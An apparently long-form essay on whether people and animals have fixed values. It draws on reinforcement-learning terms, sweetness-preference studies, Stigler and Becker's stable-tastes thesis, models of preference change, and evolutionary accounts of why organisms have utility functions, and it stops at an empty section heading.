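# Do biological agents have fixed values? Evolution, development and the stability of preferences

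## What it means for a value to be fixed

Economists, psychologists, biologists and philosophers all study what people and animals want, and they disagree about how much of it changes. Economists have commonly taken an agent's preferences as given and explained changes in behaviour by changes in prices, income or information. Psychologists survey the same people years apart to see whether what they want has changed. Biologists study how genes and environment together build the brain that produces these wants. All of this work bears on whether any part of what a biological agent wants stays the same regardless of its environment.

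A man who wanted the sweetest drink he could get when he was nine now finds it cloying. A woman has a child and starts to rank the child's safety above plans she had held for a decade. A Catholic becomes a Buddhist. All three want different things than before, but it is harder to say whether any underlying value stayed the same. The convert may have wanted all along to live rightly and changed her mind about what that takes, or she may have stopped caring about one thing and started caring about another, and these would look much alike from the outside.

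Psychologists usually describe values as "relatively stable" after childhood, a phrase that doesn't specify what stays the same and what changes. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a twelve-year panel study, uses the same description but says adults' values might still change in response to events such as war or a pandemic, the physical decline of old age, and turning points such as marriage or parenthood.

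### Seven terms and a mouse

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, whatever its source. Preferences can change easily. Someone who prefers the left-hand street because the bakery is on it will prefer the other street if the bakery moves there, though she still wants bread. A *final goal* is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake, and a *value* is the agent's lasting disposition to favour such an outcome for its own sake. Psychologists often use "value" more narrowly. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, values are broad goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles, which would exclude a liking for sugar. The wider definition has the advantage of covering animals, which have likings but, as far as anyone knows, no guiding principles.

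A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent's choices maximise the expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a week by the sea has the number 10, a week in the mountains 6 and a week at home 0, then an even chance of the sea or home has an expected value of 5, and the agent chooses the mountains over that chance. The definition does not require the numbers to be stored in the agent's brain, and they may only summarise its choices.

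The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns from reward, which many researchers also use to model animals and people. The *reward signal* is the momentary signal, such as the taste of sugar, from which an agent learns what to pursue. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much of that signal each event produces. A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of the future reward that a situation or action will bring. Researchers in this field call these predictions "values", which is confusing because a prediction of reward is not a disposition to favour something for its own sake.

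A mouse shows why the terms come apart. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, describes one that hears a sound and then receives cheese, which carries a reward of 1. A standard learning rule updates the mouse's value estimate V by the difference δ between what it found and what it expected:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s), and then new V(s) = old V(s) + δ

Here s is hearing the sound, s′ is the situation that follows, and r is the reward. At first the mouse expects nothing, so δ = [1 + 0] − 0 = 1, and its estimate for the sound rises to 1. The next time, δ = [1 + 0] − 1 = 0, and it has nothing left to learn. (Working models usually add only a fraction of δ at each step, so that the estimate climbs gradually.)

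Suppose the mouse now has two doors, one marked by a tone and one by a bell, with the cheese behind the tone door. It learns to prefer that door. An experimenter then moves the cheese behind the bell door. When the mouse tries the tone door, it finds nothing, δ is −1, and its estimate for that door falls to 0. Once it has tried the bell door, its estimate for that door rises to 1. The mouse's preference between the doors has reversed, but its reward function has not changed, since cheese still yields 1. A utility function that gives 1 to eating cheese and 0 to going without describes the mouse equally well before and after the move.

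Suppose instead that the cheese stays behind the tone door and a drug dulls the mouse's taste for it, so that cheese now yields a reward of 0.2. The reward function has changed, but the preference has not. Until the mouse eats again, its value estimate is still 1, so it still chooses the tone door. After it eats, the estimate drops to 0.2, but it keeps choosing that door because the other one yields nothing. An observer who recorded only the mouse's choices would conclude that what it wants had not changed.

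The example leaves open whether the mouse is after the cheese or the signal. In the simplest models, the agent learns from the reward signal and also tries to maximise it. De Font-Reaulx argues that these two roles separate in natural agents. If the signal were the aim, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it, whereas people regard such behaviour (compulsive scrolling through bad news, say) as a malfunction and can resist it on reflection. The talk's proposal, which is contested, is that reward signals are evidence about some further quantity that the mind is trying to increase. The distinction between signal and aim is useful even without that proposal. If the aim is healthy eating and the signal is the taste of sugar, an agent that learns only from the signal will not accurately estimate what serves its aim. So a constant reward signal for sugar would not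 by itself show that the agent has a constant final goal.

### Four senses of "fixed"

Arguments about human nature easily confuse different kinds of permanence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) cites Mameli and Bateson, who counted as many as 26 properties that scientists have associated with the word "innate". "Fixed" has fewer senses, but there are at least four, and something can be fixed in any one of these senses without being fixed in all of them.

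- **Constant over a lifetime.** A girl takes up her father's football club at six and follows it until she dies. Her loyalty is constant for practically her whole life, but it is not the same across environments: had the family lived in another city, she would have followed another club.
- **The same across environments.** Sexual desire arrives at puberty in more or less any surroundings that a child can grow up in. It is not constant over a lifetime, since a six-year-old does not have it.
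- **Beyond the reach of the agent's own learning.** In many reptiles the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes a male or a female. Sex is not a value, though an animal's choice of whom to court presumably follows from it. The embryo learns nothing, and yet the result differs from one environment to another.
- **Shared by all members of the species.** The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that everyone believes that water quenches thirst, and that people nevertheless learn this. A universal wish for water in particular, as opposed to relief from a dry throat, may owe its universality to the same lesson.

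A liking can be shared by a whole species and still change over a person's life, as it did for the man who lost his sweet tooth. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (Prinz, 2023), a review by an employee of the German Sugar Association, describes the preference for sweetness as universal in primates, visible in the faces of newborns, strongest in childhood and adolescence, and weaker afterwards. We cannot infer from the fact that everyone has a preference whether a person can lose it, or what would make them lose it.

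### A changing want can come from an unchanging rule

Suppose a glass of water is worth 10 to a dehydrated person and 1 to her an hour later, after she has drunk her fill, while a sandwich is worth 5 to her throughout. She chooses the water at first and the sandwich an hour later. Her preference has reversed, but it would be odd to say that her values have changed. The rule that links her thirst to the worth of water is the same at both times, and only her thirst has changed. A preference that varies with the agent's condition according to a constant rule is a *state-dependent preference*.

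People's preference for sweet taste depends partly on their blood glucose. According to *The Human Sweet Tooth*, the preference increases when a rise in insulin leaves less glucose available in the blood.

The question "does this person want the same thing as before?" can be about what she wants or about the rule that determines what she wants. Suppose a glass of water is worth 10 to her when she is dehydrated. A drug that made it worth 1 however dehydrated she was would change the rule. An experimenter can tell such a change from an ordinary change of condition by returning her to the same level of dehydration. If the glass is worth 10 to her again, the rule has not changed.

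That check is not always possible, since we can't return a grown man to the age of nine to see whether he likes the sweet drink again. We could add age as an input to the rule that describes his preferences and call the rule constant, but if we may add any input we like, we can describe any change in preference this way. The new mother raises the same difficulty. Perhaps, long before the birth, she was already disposed to put a child first if she had one, and the birth met that condition. Or perhaps months of feeding and carrying the child created a new value. Both accounts predict that she will now rank the child above her other plans. They differ over what would have happened if she had given birth but never cared for the baby, which an experiment could settle, at least in animals.

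Biologists call a motivation such as hunger an *innate drive* if the genome, rather than learning, builds its source. A *learned value*, such as caring about justice or a football club, comes from experience. The sharpness of this distinction is disputed. A *reaction norm* is the mapping from environments to the traits that one genotype develops in them. For the reptile eggs, it maps temperature to sex, and it stays the same even though the hatchlings differ. It has the same structure as the thirst rule, but it operates only once, over the course of development, and its result may be permanent.

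*Canalisation* is the tendency of development to reach the same result despite differences in genes or environment. The biologist C. H. Waddington, who introduced the term, pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys, where the deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball into the next one. A trait's reaction norm is a graph of the trait against the environment. For a strongly canalised trait, this graph is a flat line, at least over the range of environments tested.

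A bird's song is more or less fixed only with respect to a particular influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison by Griffiths and Machery of two North American birds. The song of the brown-headed cowbird depends rather little on hearing other males, while the song sparrow's depends on it heavily, so the cowbird's song looks more fixed. But the cowbird's song is more sensitive than that of most sparrows to how females respond during courtship, and by that measure it is the less fixed of the two.

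### The test

The remedy is to say what the trait is supposed to be fixed against. Elizabeth O'Neill has proposed that scientists who call a trait innate should always name the environments in which it does and does not vary. *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, a short essay, defends the innate–acquired distinction but reaches a compatible view. It argues that the distinction is a matter of degree, and that it is useful because it helps people work out where and when to intervene to change a trait.

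Testing whether a value is fixed means naming the part of the agent that is supposed to be fixed, naming an intervention, and saying whether the intervention changes that part.

Children and adolescents like sweeter drinks than adults do, and the difference seems to lie in the liking itself rather than in how well they taste sugar. In *Relationship between Sucrose Taste Detection Thresholds and Preferences in Children*, Petty, Salame and colleagues (2020) gave people in all three age groups pairs of sugar solutions and asked them to point to the one they liked better. Children and adolescents preferred a sweetness equal to about 12 sugar cubes in a 230 ml glass of water, and adults about 8. Children also needed a stronger solution than adults did to tell sugar from plain water (10.2 millimoles per litre, against 6.8). But within each age group, people with duller taste did not prefer sweeter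 drinks, and adolescents liked their drinks as sweet as children did although they could detect weaker solutions.

Growing up is the intervention in that comparison, and the evidence for its effect is indirect. Petty and colleagues compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, and 190 of their 205 adults were women, whereas the younger groups were more mixed. Still, the result agrees with much earlier work.

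By contrast, a change of diet had no detectable effect on how much adults liked sweetness in Sweet Tooth, a trial reviewed in *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026). The 180 participants spent six months on diets that drew 10–15%, 25–30% or 40–45% of their energy from sweet-tasting foods, then tasted real foods that ranged from not sweet to extremely sweet. In the months after the trial, people on the low and high diets went back to eating about as many sweet foods as before. Some of the reviewers ran the trial and one works for the food company Cargill, so independent replication would be welcome. The reviewers note that their null results show only that no difference was detectable under these conditions, and that effects on children remain uncertain.

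*Exposure to a slightly sweet lipid-based nutrient supplement during early life* followed up a trial of the supplement in Ghana and tested 624 children aged four to six. Those who had received the supplement preferred an average sugar concentration of 14.9%, compared with 14.2% for the others. Chance could easily produce that gap, which was well within the five-point margin the researchers had set. Only 381 of the children gave reliable answers, but the result was much the same among them.

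The liking for sweetness thus appears to withstand six months of an altered diet in adulthood and a mildly sweet supplement in infancy, but not adolescence. Whether it seems fixed therefore depends on which study one reads. A single intervention that changes the liking is enough to show that it is not fixed against everything, but no number of failed interventions can show that it is, because an untried one might still change it.

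Five things might be the part that stays the same when sweets lose their appeal, a child arrives or a faith changes. They run from the most abstract to the most familiar:

1. **A utility function found by redescription**: some assignment of numbers, however complicated, that a person's choices maximise both before and after every apparent change.
2. **Reproductive fitness**: expected reproductive success, measured in descendants or copies of genes, as the goal behind all the others.
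3. **Innate drives**, such as hunger, thirst and the liking for sweetness, together with the reward function that they supply.
4. **The developmental programme**: the rules by which a genome and its surroundings build those drives in the first place.
5. **Learned values**, which begin as products of experience but might, once they have formed, hold firm against whatever experience comes later.

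## Can every change of preference be redescribed as a fixed utility function?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, claimed that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in taste. To Stigler and Becker, it meant that we don't argue over tastes for the same reason that we don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They concluded that when people start to behave differently, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes and never explain it by a change in tastes.

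The claim looks false if tastes are for goods like records and shoes, so Stigler and Becker supposed that people want such goods only for what they can make with them. In their account, a household combines goods with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the appreciation of music or social distinction. The utility function assigns numbers to amounts of these commodities. A commodity has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, which is the money and time the household needs to produce one more unit. The shadow price can fall while prices in the shops stay the same.

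Independent support for this view comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.

### A listener who gets better at listening

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that the man's taste may stay the same while he gets better at listening.

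Suppose Ada has 20 free hours a week to divide between music and everything else, and her utility function is

U = 4√M + Z

where M is units of music appreciation and Z is the hours left for other things. The square root means that each further unit of appreciation adds less than the one before. While Ada is a beginner, an hour of listening yields one unit. Four hours of music give her 4 × 2 + 16 = 24, and no other division of her week does better (three hours or five would give about 23.9).

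Over years of listening, she learns to hear more in the music, so an hour now yields two units. If she kept to four hours, she would get 4√8 + 16, or about 27.3. With eight hours she gets 4 × 4 + 12 = 28, the maximum. She now listens twice as much as before, although her utility function has not changed.

Greater skill does not always have this effect. Ruth has the same 20 hours, but her utility function is U = Z − 16/M. As a beginner she also listens for four hours. When her skill doubles, she cuts her listening to about 2.8 hours, and her appreciation still rises from 4 units to about 5.7. Further appreciation is worth little to Ruth once she has a moderate amount, so she takes part of the gain as free time.

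Ada and Ruth differ in their elasticity of demand for appreciation, which is roughly the percentage by which the amount they want rises when its price falls by one per cent. Let p be the hours it takes to produce a unit, and let the amount demanded be M = k·p^(−ε), where k is a constant and ε is the elasticity. Hours of listening are then

t = p·M = k·p^(1−ε)

Skill lowers p, so hours rise with skill only if ε is greater than 1. The value of ε is 2 for Ada and ½ for Ruth. In Stigler and Becker's full model, listening today also builds skill for later, so they stated the condition more loosely, saying that hours are more likely to rise with exposure when demand for appreciation is more elastic. Young people have more years to use a skill, so part of their listening is an investment, and the habit may be stronger in youth than in old age.

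Survey evidence is compatible with this account but doesn't establish it. According to *Demand* (2011), a chapter on the demand for culture, Favaro and Frateschi found that Italians who actively took part in music listened to all kinds of it, while non-musicians kept to popular music. Musical training may have broadened the musicians' tastes, or people whose tastes were already broad may have been more likely to take up an instrument.

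### Putting the past into the utility function

Heroin works the other way round from music in Stigler and Becker's theory. The commodity is euphoria, and each dose reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from later ones. Ruth's function, with doses in place of hours and the rest of the budget as Z, shows what follows. A new user who gets one unit of euphoria per dose takes four doses. Once a dose yields only a quarter of a unit, he takes eight doses and gets two units. His use has doubled, his euphoria has halved, and he has had the same utility function throughout. (The calculation leaves out foresight. In the full theory, a user who expects the damage takes less from the start, or never starts.)

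Heroin use thus grows only if demand is inelastic, and time spent on music grows only if demand is elastic. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes the addiction, whereas the usual view is that the addiction makes demand inelastic. However, their theory takes the inelasticity as given, and they admitted that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

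Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* later included the effects of past consumption in the utility function itself. A person's *extended preferences* rank combinations of what she consumes now and the "personal capital" left by her past consumption. Suppose a cup of coffee costs the equivalent of 2 and is worth 1 to someone who had none yesterday and 3 to someone who had one. A man who thinks only about today never buys a first cup, but if a colleague gives him one on Monday, he buys one on Tuesday and every day after that. The free cup permanently changes his behaviour, but the rule that links yesterday's coffee to the worth of today's stays the same. Becker's agents also look ahead, so they would count the effect of today's cup on the worth of tomorrow's and might start without the gift.

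Extended preferences are state-dependent preferences in which the state is past consumption, as thirst is the state in a preference for water. They are also closer to the 1977 theory than they look. If S is the number of units of appreciation that an hour of listening yields, we can write Ada's utility function as U = 4√(S·t) + Z. This function describes a woman whose taste for appreciation never changes, but also one who grows fonder of an hour of listening the more she has done, as Marshall thought. Both descriptions predict the same hours. To choose between them we would need a separate measure of appreciation or skill, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the components of household production are very difficult to determine.

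### Does the claim exclude anything?

Gene Callahan, writing in Mises Daily in 2001, complained that Stigler and Becker had defined changes in taste "out of existence" by modelling each one as a change in consumption capital. A general argument lies behind the complaint:

1. Every choice has circumstances of its own, such as a date, a history of earlier choices and a set of alternatives.
2. A theorist may include any of these circumstances in the description of an outcome, so that tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday count as different outcomes.
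3. If the descriptions are detailed enough, no outcome ever comes up twice, so no choice can conflict with an earlier one.
4. The agent's choices then maximise a function that assigns 1 to every outcome she chose and 0 to every outcome she passed over.
5. Some fixed utility function therefore fits any sequence of choices whatever, and the claim that a person has one excludes nothing.

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. If her utility function may depend only on the drink, Monday's choice requires a higher number for tea and Tuesday's a higher number for coffee, so no function fits (unless she is indifferent between them). If it may also depend on the day, this one fits:

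| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 |

The function is "fixed" in that a single table covers both days. But if she had chosen tea twice, another table would have fitted just as well, and neither would predict what she will drink on Wednesday. No experiment could show that such a function had changed, because the theorist could always add more columns to fit whatever she chose after a drug, a bereavement or a new religion.

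The argument is valid, so a defender has to restrict premise 2. Suppose the theorist commits in advance to a function that depends only on the drink and the weather. Monday was cold and Tuesday was warm, so the function gives tea the higher number on cold days and coffee the higher number on warm ones. It predicts that she will order tea on the next cold day, and if she orders coffee, the theorist was wrong.

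Stigler and Becker accepted restrictions of this kind. They required every change in behaviour to come from a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, and they required people to want less of a commodity when its shadow price rose. They objected to unstable tastes because these leave the theorist with "endless degrees of freedom". But they allowed themselves to introduce new commodities, which also gives the theorist considerable freedom. To explain fashion, they supposed that people want social distinction. This assumption at least yields testable predictions, such as that fashions will concentrate on visible goods that soon wear out, and so affect clothes more than car pistons and furniture more than houses.

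At the start of the article they described their thesis as an assertion about the world, but near the end they called it "trivial", since it was only a recommendation that economists apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. The second description seems right insofar as "tastes are stable" is a research policy. No observation could refute that policy, though observations can refute the particular models economists build by following it.

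### An addict and a convert

The theory predicts that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will do little to reduce addicts' use of it, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive good, such as concerts, will reduce use a good deal. Stigler and Becker pointed out that economists can estimate the elasticity separately, from how people respond to changes in the prices of what they use to produce the commodity. If people with a harmful addiction cut back sharply when the price rose, that would count against the theory.

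This prediction doesn't show whether the addict's utility function is fixed, because he would also be insensitive to heroin's price if the drug had given him a new and overriding want for it. A better test is to put him back in his original condition, as with the dehydrated woman and her glass of water. Suppose that after years of abstinence a dose affects him as it did at first. If only his capacity for euphoria ever changed, he should now want heroin no more than a novice does. If he still craves it, either his utility function has changed or the drug left some other trace that has not worn off. An explanation that relies on such a trace is testable only if the theorist named the trace beforehand, rather than adding it to fit the result.

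The 1977 article mentions religion only in passing. In a footnote, Stigler and Becker repeated a colleague's explanation that few Jews were farmers because people who have often had to flee invest in skills, which they can take with them, rather than in land. They granted that someone might then ask why these people were Jews and not Christians or Muslims, but did not pursue the question.

Their account of custom does extend to conversion. They argued that older people change their ways less than younger people because they have more knowledge and skill tied to the old ways and fewer years in which to benefit from new ones. A lifelong Catholic has learned prayers, rites and a way of reading scripture, and many of her friends are in the parish. On this theory, we would expect converts to be mostly young. We would also expect Catholics to become Anglicans more often than Buddhists, because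 they could use most of what they already know as Anglicans but little of it as Buddhists. Both expectations could turn out false. But even if both are true, the reason may be that the young acquire new values more easily, and that people more readily take up values similar to those they already hold.

To find out whether a convert's values have changed, we need to vary what she believes. Suppose two Catholics, Clare and Teresa, both value closeness to God at 10 and a morning's meditation at 4, and both think there is a 0.6 chance that Mass will bring them closer to God. Mass has an expected value of 6, so they go. Clare then reads some theology and lowers her probability to 0.3. Teresa's probability stays at 0.6, but she comes to value closeness to God at only 5. Mass is now worth 3 to each of them, and both switch to meditation. If a friend then persuades them that the probability is 0.7,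 Clare goes back to Mass, which is now worth 7 to her, but Teresa keeps meditating because Mass is worth only 3.5 to her.

A defender of fixed tastes could reply that Teresa only ever wanted closeness to God as a means to peace of mind, and has discovered that it brings less peace than she thought. That may be so, and we could test it by changing her mind about what brings peace. But if the defender responds to every failed test by proposing some deeper want, the theory once again rules nothing out.

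Successful redescription would also remove from the utility function most of what people have in mind when they ask whether someone's values have changed. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, follows Becker in modelling virtue as a form of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. On this approach, a man who becomes honest has acquired a better tool but wants the same things as before. This seems to be the wrong description of a man who stays honest when honesty no longer benefits him. Once theorists have reclassified virtue, faith and the love of music as skills, what remains in the utility function may well be constant, but it is a short list of things like euphoria and distinction.

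### Treating the change as real

Some philosophers prefer models in which the wants themselves can change. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Richard Bradley compares three models of how a person revises her preferences. In *classical conditioning*, only her information changes. In *Jeffrey conditioning*, her prior beliefs may change too, but her fundamental desires stay fixed. In *generalised conditioning*, her fundamental desires may also change. Clare fits either of the first two models, but on the numbers given, Teresa fits only generalised conditioning.

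Bradley's framework does not explain why Teresa came to care less about God. According to Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* (2011), the model starts with a change in some preferences and determines how the others must change to remain consistent. Grüne-Yanoff also argues that the model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change. Stigler and Becker can fairly reply that they at least required an explanation for each change in behaviour.

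Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose a model in which a person ranks options by the properties that currently motivate her. Her ranking changes when different properties come to motivate her. After an attack of gallstones, for instance, someone may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich.

Their worked example is a choice among four cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. Beneath all the eater's preferences lies a *weighing relation*, a ranking of combinations of properties. Hers puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. Her preferences then depend on what she attends to:

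| Properties that motivate her | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes tied, above both plain ones |
| Health only | Both healthy cakes tied, above both unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tied |

Choosing between the plain healthy cake and the sweet unhealthy one, she picks the sweet one if only sweetness motivates her, is indifferent if neither property does, and otherwise picks the healthy one. Her choice can change without her learning anything new about either cake. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, an earlier paper by Dietrich and List (2009), argued that the standard theory cannot account for changes that come from experience or psychological shifts rather than from new information.

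Dietrich and List give several reasons why we cannot, in general, keep preferences fixed by describing outcomes more finely and treating every reversal as the result of learning. This approach requires a person to have assigned some probability to every relevant outcome beforehand, so she could never have been unaware of one. Learning only rules possibilities out, so it cannot easily explain someone who switches back and forth, say by attending to health on weekdays and to taste on Saturdays. And she would need beliefs and preferences over more finely described outcomes than is psychologically plausible.

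They add the case of a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that seeing wine would reverse his present preference for not drinking. If his preferences were fixed and the bar taught him nothing, he could go in and not drink. A defender of fixed utility might answer that his utility function gives craving a negative value, so he stays outside to avoid it. To distinguish the two explanations, suppose he has no money and no one will buy him a drink. He can then safely go in if his only concern was that he would change his mind and drink, but he should still stay out if he wants to avoid the craving.

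Dietrich and List's model has more adjustable parts than the standard one, and they consider whether it could fit any behaviour. They answer that limiting any one part makes the model testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels, so someone who strictly ranks nine options would refute the model. The man who lost his sweet tooth is a harder case for it. If sweetness alone motivated his choice of drink both at age nine and now, no single weighing relation fits both choices, because he used to rank "sweet" above "not sweet" and now ranks it below. Either the weighing relation has changed, or some other property of the drink, such as sickliness, has begun to matter to him.

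So even this account, on which preferences really do change, keeps the weighing relation constant. Dietrich and List acknowledge that this relation could be called a stable preference over options as the person perceives them, and they suggest that psychology may have to decide between the two interpretations. Their model does not explain how a person comes to have one weighing relation rather than another.

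## Is reproductive fitness the fixed goal?

Natural selection offers an explanation of why people want some things more than others. If wants are at least partly heritable, those that led people to leave more descendants became more common. One proposal is that every organism has therefore always had a single goal, fitness (expected reproductive success), and that food, sex, status and friendship are only means to it. On this view, a boy's liking for sweet drinks and a mother's concern for her child serve the same final goal, which no environment can change.

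The claim that reproductive fitness is the fixed goal can be tested by counting descendants, whereas a theorist can fit a utility function to any set of choices. Someone who regularly and knowingly passes up chances to have more descendants isn't maximising fitness.

### What selection favours and what an organism pursues

Many salmon breed once and then die. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, explains this by the dangers of the journey upriver. A large fish in a small, clear stream is unlikely to survive to breed again, so salmon that held something back for a second attempt left fewer descendants than those that put everything into the first. Selection favoured the strategy because it raised fitness, but it doesn't follow that salmon represent fitness, or that they would change their behaviour if another strategy would leave more descendants. Sterelny suspects that even in safe streams,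 salmon would not spread their breeding over several attempts.

Behaviour can be flexible without having fitness as its goal. Large male cuttlefish guard females, while small males imitate females to get access to them. A male's behaviour may therefore change as he grows, but the rule he follows is based on his size, not on how many offspring he can expect.

People, unlike salmon, can think about their descendants. So why did selection not produce people who want only descendants and treat a meal purely as a step towards having them?

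### Choosing between a wood and a shore

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) addresses this question using a *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each option yields varying amounts of food, and each amount produces offspring at a certain rate. The individual doesn't know the odds but makes choices over a long time.

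Suppose an animal can feed in a wood or on a shore. Each extra unit of food adds less to its reproduction than the one before, so that the reproductive worth of a day's food is its square root:

| | Food per day | Average food | Average reproductive worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Always 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Shore | 9 or 0, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The shore yields more food, but the wood yields more offspring. Robson showed that a simple rule of thumb can find the better option. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, describes how it works:

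1. The animal visits the two places alternately.
2. It keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them (here, the worth of the wood's food minus the worth of the shore's).
3. When the total passes a critical value in either direction, the animal stops experimenting and goes to the better place from then on.

Each pair of visits adds either 2 − 3 = −1 or 2 − 0 = 2, so the total rises by half a point on average. If the animal settles when the total reaches 5 in either direction, it settles on the shore by mistake about 8% of the time. If it waits for 10, the error rate falls below 1%. In a long enough life, the loss from the extra trials is negligible. The rule requires no beliefs about probabilities, in the sense that the animal never needs to estimate how often the shore fails. But the animal does need the right utility function. If it added up food instead of the square root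 of food, the total would drift the other way, and a patient animal would usually settle on the shore.

Robson also proved a converse, that any rule that achieves the best result whatever the odds must have this utility function implicit in it. Suppose the shore yields 9 units with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its average worth is then 3p, while the wood's is 2. A rule that always ends up at the better place must therefore switch from the wood to the shore when p passes 2/3. An observer who sees the switch at that point can infer that the animal treats 4 units as two-thirds as good as 9, even if its brain contains no such number. By varying the amounts of food, the observer could recover the whole function.

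This function mirrors the effect of food on reproduction, but it assigns its numbers to food. In principle the animal could count its offspring instead. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) argues that this would work badly because one individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate the point with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. Someone who tries each option once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will commit to A with probability 4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3. She can then expect 14/9 offspring (about 1.56). Someone born with a liking for A always chooses it and can expect 5/3 (about 1.67). If the two types start out equally common and breed true, the second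 will be about twice as numerous after ten generations. So selection for fitness can favour individuals who pursue something other than fitness.

Vromen doubts that Robson has explained where utility functions come from. He objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced anything like the bandit problem, and that the rule works only if a creature can already experience utilities and has a good memory. He imagines a simpler creature that stays where it is if its last experience satisfied it and otherwise moves. If only a meal worth more than 2.5 satisfies this creature, it will leave the wood after every visit and stay on the shore until a bad day. It will therefore spend two-thirds of its time in the worse place, even though it has the right utility function. Vromen concludes that Robson has shown the advantage of reasoning well with utilities rather than of having them.

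Some animals seem capable of the kind of learning Robson had in mind. He cites an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits faced a two-armed bandit. The birds gave up better short-term returns to gather information, and they came within 5% of the theoretical maximum payoff. This partly answers the worry about memory, though it does not show that such problems shaped our ancestors. Vromen's simpler creature also does not contradict the converse result, because that result concerns only rules that always find the best option. It applies to real animals only insofar as they come close to doing so.

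### Why people want food and not only offspring

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that a good choice depends on information from two sources: evolution and the person's own observation. Food improved survival for many generations, so selection shaped people to like it. Each person would waste effort by working out for herself that food helps her survive. But she can see where the food is today, which her ancestors couldn't have known.

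In their model, fitness y depends on an action x and a state of the world σ, which nobody observes directly:

y = φ(x, σ)

Rayo and Robson's model has two signals about the state: s, which reflects conditions that stayed constant over evolutionary time, and t, which the individual learns from her own surroundings. "Nature" is a principal who knows s and chooses a utility function for an agent who knows t. The agent then chooses the x that maximises her expected utility given t. Rayo and Robson intend Nature's choice as a metaphor for a process in which people whose utility functions best promote fitness come to dominate the population.

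Rayo and Robson favour an arrangement in which the utility function reflects s and the individual takes t into account when she chooses. They reject two simpler arrangements as unrealistic. In the first, people know s from birth and maximise expected offspring. But nobody is born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system makes for healthier children, and people instead seem to like how such mates smell. In the second, the utility function prescribes the best action for every possible t, which would make a person an automaton with no use for inference.

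Suppose σ is the number of portions of fatty food per week that would be best for a woman's fitness, and that her fitness falls with the square of her distance from it, so y = −(x − σ)². Ancestral experience points to s = 10, and her own observations point to t = 2. The ancestral signal has a variance of 1, while hers is less precise, with a variance of 3. The ancestral signal therefore deserves a weight of

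λ = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 3/4

and the best number of portions in the light of both signals is

x* = λs + (1 − λ)t = 7.5 + 0.5 = 8

She has no access to s, so if offspring were all she wanted, she would eat two portions. Rayo and Robson show that the following utility function leads her to the right number anyway:

U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)² = −(x − σ)² − 3(x − 10)²

On her own evidence, the first term is best at 2 and the second at 10. The second counts three times as much, so the expected total is greatest at 8. Liking fat is enough, even if she doesn't know why it was good for her ancestors.

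By her own estimate, eating eight portions instead of two lowers her expected number of offspring, yet a utility function that serves fitness as well as possible makes her eat eight. Rayo and Robson prove that, under their assumptions, a utility function of offspring alone generally cannot produce the best choices. Their own function does include offspring, as y, but y depends on x and σ, so the same function can be written without mentioning offspring. Including y therefore doesn't show that people have fitness as one final goal among several.

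How far the function departs from expected fitness depends on which signal is more precise. In their example, a hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the many river crossings are more dangerous in total. An instinctive fear of large carnivores serves the hiker well because there is rarely a good reason to approach a polar bear. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left to their own judgement.

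### A scale that moves

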